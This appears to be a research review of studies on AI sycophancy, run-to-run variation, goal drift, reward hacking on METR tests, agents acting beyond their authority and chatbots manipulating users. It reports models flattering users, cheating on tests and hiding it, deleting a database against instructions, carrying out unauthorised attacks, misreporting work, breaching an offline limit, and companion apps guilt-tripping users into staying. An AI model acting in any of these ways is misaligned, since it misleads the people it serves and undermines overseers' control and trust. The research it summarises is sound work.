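The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so they reflect American norms and aren't necessarily right. But the models also endorsed the user's action in 47% of their clear verdicts on statements about harmful conduct, such as deceiving someone or neglecting a responsibility.

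Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the human consensus that they were wrong. In the second, they described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers built one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as commercial models and another to avoid sycophancy.

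On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own quarrel rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who used the other version. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to gullible people. One possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

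Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiments don't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more stubborn or the other one made them less so. The comparison is still informative for a company choosing between two versions of a product. The study also measured people's intentions immediately after the chat, and some of them may have apologised the following week anyway. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

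Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Training on these ratings would make a model more sycophantic, and training on return visits might do the same. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would therefore work only if people's opinions of such a chatbot worsened over time, for example after a friend stopped answering their calls.

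Sycophancy may now be less common in ordinary use than the Reddit test suggests. In a 2026 study quoted by Willison, who blogs about language models, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Reddit result, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately selected quarrels in which the user was wrong, whereas many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. Anthropic was also evaluating its own model. Even so, it found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can't easily check answers on these subjects, and in a conversation about a quarrel, the model has only the user's account.

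## Do AI agents keep to the goals they are given?

Training on users' ratings can teach a model to hide a failed booking, but agents can also depart from their goals when nobody is rating them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested agents for variation between runs, goal drift, reward hacking and actions beyond their authority. The results are hard to interpret because newer agents tend to have more capable models, longer tasks and more freedom to act, and each could affect consistency differently.

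### Variation between runs

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks that the agent completes. That number doesn't reveal whether an agent that completed a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore ran each task five times and compared the runs on three measures:

- Outcome consistency is high if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task. If p is the share of successful runs, the score for the task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is about predictability rather than success.
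- Trajectory consistency is high if the agent takes similar steps each time. It combines a score for the mix of actions with a score for their order. Suppose a shopping agent searches, opens a page, compares prices and buys, but in the next run compares prices before opening the page. The mix of actions is the same, so that score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits to a list of four actions, so the score for order is 0.5.
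- Resource consistency is high if the agent uses similar amounts of time, money and computing in each run. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average these ratios and take e to the power of minus the result. If cost were the only resource, an agent that spends $1 on average, with a standard deviation of 50 cents, would score about 0.61.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible gains on the general tasks. Overall reliability also covers how well an agent copes with changed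 conditions and predicts its own success. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but perform them in a different order.

More capable models weren't generally more consistent. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so have more room to vary. The measure may also explain part of the result, since a weak model that fails a hard task five times gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, but reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, don't offer that setting. This complicates the comparison over time, because some newer models may have had a source of variation that older ones lacked. Reasoning models were still more reliable in general.

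Even a small chance of failure matters when an agent repeats a task. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Someone who uses it to pay a weekly bill for eight weeks will more likely than not have at least one failed payment. But an average of 90% could also come from an agent that always pays nine kinds of bill correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its user could find out which kind it gets wrong and pay those bills by hand.

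Real agents fall between these two cases. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and solved 45.4% of the tasks three times out of three. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 19% three times out of three. The agent was therefore dependable on many tasks and erratic on others.

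### Why the same agent gets different results

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested possible causes of this variation one at a time. Removing randomness from word choice made two small models more reliable but a third less reliable, so this randomness explains only part of the problem. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment that didn't affect the task lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

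Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi 2.5's rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%, but it reached 63.4% when a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt and let it try again, up to five times.

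This is fairly direct evidence that underspecification, one part of agency, reduces consistency. With the same model and task, the agent was more consistent when the instructions left less open. The gain would probably be smaller with real users, because the clarifications came from the program that marked the tasks, and real users often don't know exactly what they want until they see a result they dislike.

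Agents also vary because they choose different plans. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent a plan based on its own earlier attempts, then revised the plan after another round. The share of clarified tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the initial plan, then rose to 66.2% with the revised one. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were based on incomplete feedback because it often solved tasks with code, making changes that their software couldn't see.

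### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

An agent that fails unpredictably poses a different risk from one that repeats the same mistake. If an agent asked for the cheapest train ticket always ignores the user's railcard, the user can learn to correct it. If it sometimes books the wrong day and sometimes the wrong city, the user has to check everything. But a consistent mistake could also mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, and a capable agent might pursue it effectively.

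Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of error models make. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that remains in the model's average behaviour over many attempts, and variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when errors are entirely random. A more accurate model can have a higher error-incoherence. For example, a model with a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.25. If an improved model has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, its bias and variance are both lower, but its error-incoherence is 0.60.

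The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so they divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Errors were still much more random in the longer half, although average accuracy was about the same.

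Task difficulty therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but the length of an attempt may not be the cause either. An agent that misreads a file early on may need extra steps to recover, in which case the error makes the attempt longer. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, most models' errors became slightly less random. Longer reasoning seems to help when it gives the model time to correct itself.

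Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that greater capability doesn't reliably bring greater consistency.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for an exam question, because a model can draft ten answers and combine them, but it rarely works for an agent, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

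Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But this conclusion comes from tasks with clear right answers, where they believe training rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink towards zero. If the objective was badly chosen, the second kind would remain, and they expect consistent errors to dominate. The watch-time recommender discussed earlier is an example, since better training only makes it follow watch time more closely.

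### Drift under pressure

In goal drift, an agent starts with the correct goal but moves away from it, so the failure falls between random error and a fixed wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. A language model manages an invented firm's portfolio and can buy and sell stocks each quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, sets a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some stocks suit this goal and others suit the competing goal of profit, so the agent has to choose between them.

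In the pressure test, the agent reads news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, none of which contains an order to change its goal. The most effective messages appealed to its training to be helpful, for example by describing how higher profits would benefit pension funds. Blunt demands worked less well.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Among the profit-seeking agents, the two more capable models scored above 0.9, and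 the two smaller models scored 0.5 to 0.6. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated drift. Drift fell most in the more capable models, so they may have interpreted the weaker prompt as allowing them to use their judgement.

In another test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its main goal, and then return to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more when the profit phase had lasted longer. They were more likely to keep profitable stocks they already held than to buy new ones. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

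To find out why longer tasks caused more drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly fell to low levels, so the amount of text wasn't the main cause. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies and actions with nonsense. Agents departed further from the goal as the number of nonsense replies grew, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. This would explain the effect of length, since a longer record contains more examples of the agent doing something other than pursuing the goal, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

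### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models. Arike and colleagues had added up an agent's investments over the whole test period, but Menon and colleagues scored its portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (goal-aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. If it then moves everything into suitable stocks, its score returns to 0.

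GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed zero drift over 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. This is a clear improvement, though the test may have become too easy. Arike and colleagues had advised against using it to compare future models because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to perfect.

Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted pressure in their own runs, generally moved even further from the goal. Reasoning models resisted better, but those from Anthropic and Google often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

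This could matter when a developer uses a cheap model for the early stages of a task and a stronger one for the rest. The stronger model may pass every test when run alone but still continue the weaker model's mistakes. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini's record included 32 steps of pursuing a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero goal drift. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

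Models can also be influenced too strongly by the record of their own earlier actions. Menon and colleagues let each model seek profits for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The reasoning version of Claude switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. An agent that keeps its old stocks because nobody told it to sell them has not clearly abandoned its goal. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini became consistently correct, while most other models improved slightly or stayed the same.

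The researchers also checked whether drift-resistant models gave more weight to the system prompt. They added a user message that contradicted it and recorded which goal each model followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, even though it was prone to drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, even though they had often resisted drift better than Qwen3. How closely a model follows its system prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep to its goal over a long task.

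### When drift would be the better choice

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages pressured the agent to treat the sickest patients first, as did the deaths of patients in critical condition, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step. The researchers measured drift as the number of patients placed in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such mistakes.

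Most newer models kept to the goal under pressure. The exceptions were the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, models recovered much better than in the stock-trading test, and only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably. The researchers think this better recovery is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio with many tools. But the tasks also differed in length and the values at stake, and the researchers ran each experiment only five times.

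An agent gets a perfect score on this test by putting insured patients ahead of people who are about to die. Many people would rather it drifted, or at least asked whether the hospital really wanted this. Drift scores measure how closely an agent keeps to its goal, not whether the goal is a good one.

Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that loses track of its goals over a long task would also find it hard to carry out a long deception. A more steadfast agent wouldn't have this limitation, and it might also resist correction. That concern is reasonable, but steadiness and openness to correction don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.1 ignored another agent's drift, yet it changed course when the researchers rewrote its own instructions. Both stock-trading experiments tested only goals that the researchers had written into the prompt, so they don't show whether the same would hold for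 a goal acquired in training.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking is different from forgetting a goal or failing at random. METR, which evaluates AI models, encountered so much reward hacking in June 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, it obtained information about the answers that it wasn't supposed to have.

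The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which implies that the model cheated every time it tried them. Models may cheat more when an honest solution is difficult, or those tasks may have been easier to exploit.

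Capability alone probably doesn't explain the cheating. METR judged that Sol's skills in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, yet Sol cheated more than the other public models METR had tested. Training may account for the difference, but METR could not isolate its effect. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A model needs some skill to find a flaw in a test, but that skill probably doesn't determine how often it cheats.

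METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had reported other incidents, including the model's attempts to conceal what it had done. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that the model had merely learned to avoid detection. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

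### Acting without permission

Agents have already exceeded their authority in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation. In their own customer-service tests, however, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The rules covered identity checks, correct payments and unauthorised changes to bookings, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

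OpenAI's recent models have moved in the opposite direction on more open-ended tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended when writing software, including taking actions they hadn't asked for, though this was still rare. OpenAI had previously used extra cautionary prompts to stop its models from overwriting people's work. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, partly to give the model more autonomy. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally good at finishing a task without overwriting anything.

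Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a larger change in simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes went ahead even when its instructions prohibited anything not on a list. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

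These cases are hard to blame on vague instructions, unlike some of the failures in the desktop and stock-trading tests. But the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The figures also count only completed attacks, so an older model that tried to attack and failed would get the same score as one that never tried. Part of the increase could therefore reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to attack. A fairer comparison would use actions that any model can perform, such as pressing a "buy" button when the user has asked only to compare prices.

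On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The news reports give no rates for these problems, so it is unclear how much worse the model was.

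In a separate incident on September 20, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. It said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

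GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before a task is complete, and this improvement may help to explain its other problems. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and getting it to push through obstacles. An agent may treat a missing password or an access restriction as an obstacle, even if its user intended it as a limit.

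Training could produce this result. Suppose an agent earns one point for every task it finishes, and 10 of its 100 training tasks can't be finished without permission it doesn't have. An agent that stops at those ten earns at most 90 points, while one that goes ahead without permission can earn 100. A penalty of more than one point per unauthorised action would remove the advantage if the developer caught every case, but the penalty would have to exceed four points if the developer caught only a quarter of them. A penalty that large would also apply whenever the checking software mistook a permitted action for a forbidden one, so the agent might learn to give up as soon as a task became difficult.

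## Do AI systems manipulate people, and does it work?

An agent that orders a washing machine without permission has exceeded its authority, but it hasn't tried to change anyone's mind. Researchers measure manipulation by how often a system uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result (its efficacy). If propensity predicted efficacy, developers could estimate a system's effects before release by counting techniques in transcripts, without running experiments with many people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both and found no consistent link between them.

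### Google DeepMind's experiments

Nine studies with 10,101 participants covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it.

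In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and give part of their bonus, $3 in the United States, to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake an extra bonus on their decision and whether to see a financial adviser. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply or ask to consult a health adviser. The researchers debriefed participants at the end.

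The chatbot had a covert goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund. For one group, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it the goal without any techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation with a partisan chatbot adds to partisan reading. No group talked to a model that argued honestly and disclosed its aim, so the experiments can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

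### How often the model used manipulative techniques

The researchers counted eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, turning the user against another group, casting doubt on the user's sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. In the policy studies, another language model checked every reply. The researchers had validated this automatic judge only for those studies.

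Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups.

The researchers also generated policy conversations with simulated users. Manipulation rates were 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3% when it was given only a goal, and 1.9% when it was asked to help the user decide. Simulated users seem to draw out more manipulation than real ones, although the researchers could also use more adversarial prompts when no person would read the replies. The low rate without a goal suggests that the model manipulated mostly because it had a side to argue for. An operator who gives a chatbot a sales target may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

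All these rates depend on the automatic judge, which was right about 95% of the time on examples that experts considered clear. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it matched ordinary readers' labels only 57% of the time. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but the exact figures could change considerably with another judge.

### Did the manipulation work?

The table gives the percentage of participants who did what the chatbot or cards were promoting, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts. A participant "strengthened" a view by starting neutral or on the favoured side and moving at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Switched" covers only participants who started on the other side.

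| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a covert goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
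| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than percentages do. In finance, 49% of the first group strengthened their preference, so the odds were 49 to 51, or about 0.96. For the cards, the odds were 17 to 83, or about 0.20. Dividing the first unrounded figure by the second gives the published odds ratio of 4.76, although the share of people who strengthened their preference was only about three times as large.

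Behaviour changed less than the beliefs people reported on a slider. The chatbot made people more willing to sign petitions and stake their bonus, but the differences in donations, supplement trials and requests for advice were not statistically significant.

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

In the policy studies, the model instructed to manipulate used the techniques more than three times as often as the model without those instructions, but neither belief nor behaviour differed significantly between the two groups. The instructions made a difference in some other cases, leading more people to strengthen their preference in finance and to switch supplements in health. But Akbulut and colleagues didn't count techniques in those studies, so it is unclear whether the techniques caused the difference.

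Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on their sources. A model that used more of both kinds would not necessarily be more persuasive. These correlations don't establish cause, because the chatbot may have used guilt on people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

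The count also leaves out the selective use of evidence. A chatbot that mentions only the good years of a risky fund uses none of the eight techniques, but it still gives a misleading picture. Both versions of Gemini had a side to promote and could choose their evidence to suit it. If this selection accounted for most of their influence, adding fear and guilt would make little difference, and training a model to avoid the eight techniques might barely reduce its influence.

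Participants did not seem to notice much. In the policy studies, people rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.50 out of 5 when the model had instructions to manipulate and 3.64 when it had only a covert goal.

Results also varied by topic and country. The chatbot did best in finance and worst in health, where the version with only a covert goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Test results from one topic and country are therefore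 a poor guide to a model's effects in another.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for the causes of persuasion in a larger study, in which 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a 200-word message it had written. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

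Larger models were modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies each time and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

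Personalisation using information such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point on average. Williams and colleagues found a different kind of targeting, in which a model learned which users would reward harmful encouragement. The small average effect doesn't rule this out, because political demographics don't predict that kind of vulnerability well.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's morals were also less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion.

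Many of those claims were wrong. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which almost 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average across the experiments was about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

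The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Users can still come away with false beliefs, but a developer could perhaps remove many of the errors without making the model less persuasive.

### Against debaters and canvassers

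The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

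| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

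Speed and length explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI may therefore not be better at arguing. The rules also limited the debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied.

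In the last experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the experiments didn't test the effect of repeated conversations.

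### Why persuasion isn't proof of manipulation

A donor who learns what £1 buys for a child and decides to give it has changed her behaviour for a good reason. Researchers can't use the size of the donation to tell her apart from someone who gave because the chatbot wore them down, so they need to know what led each person to give.

Making more claims could persuade people in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which applies. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both are compatible with honest persuasion. But people might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which is closer to bypassing their reasoning.

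Some of the evidence points towards this less comfortable explanation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. But opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did.

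A follow-up could test this more directly by showing participants which claims were false, giving them a day to check the others, and asking for their opinion again. If most of the change in opinion disappeared, the original conversation had probably worked by overwhelming people rather than informing them.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied what happens when a user tries to leave in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

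The researchers tested six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with an AI companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be neglected, or hinting at something the user would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
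|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave. It's unclear from the audit why the others behaved differently. Their makers may have instructed the chatbots to keep users from leaving, or training may have rewarded longer chats. Some replies may also come from role-play, since the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and a possessive character might try to stop any user from leaving.

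To test whether the tactics work, the researchers set up their own chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those told that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Pleading, complaints about leaving early and a role-played grab of the arm had smaller effects but still kept people longer than the polite farewell.

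Curiosity kept participants reading after the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to reply to the more controlling messages. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. Part of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were trying to leave without being rude.

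This is stronger evidence of manipulation than a change of opinion would be, because the users had just said what they wanted and the chatbot worked against it. The harm each time is small, on average at most about a minute and a half of the user's time. It could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion chatbot every night, but the experiment involved only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

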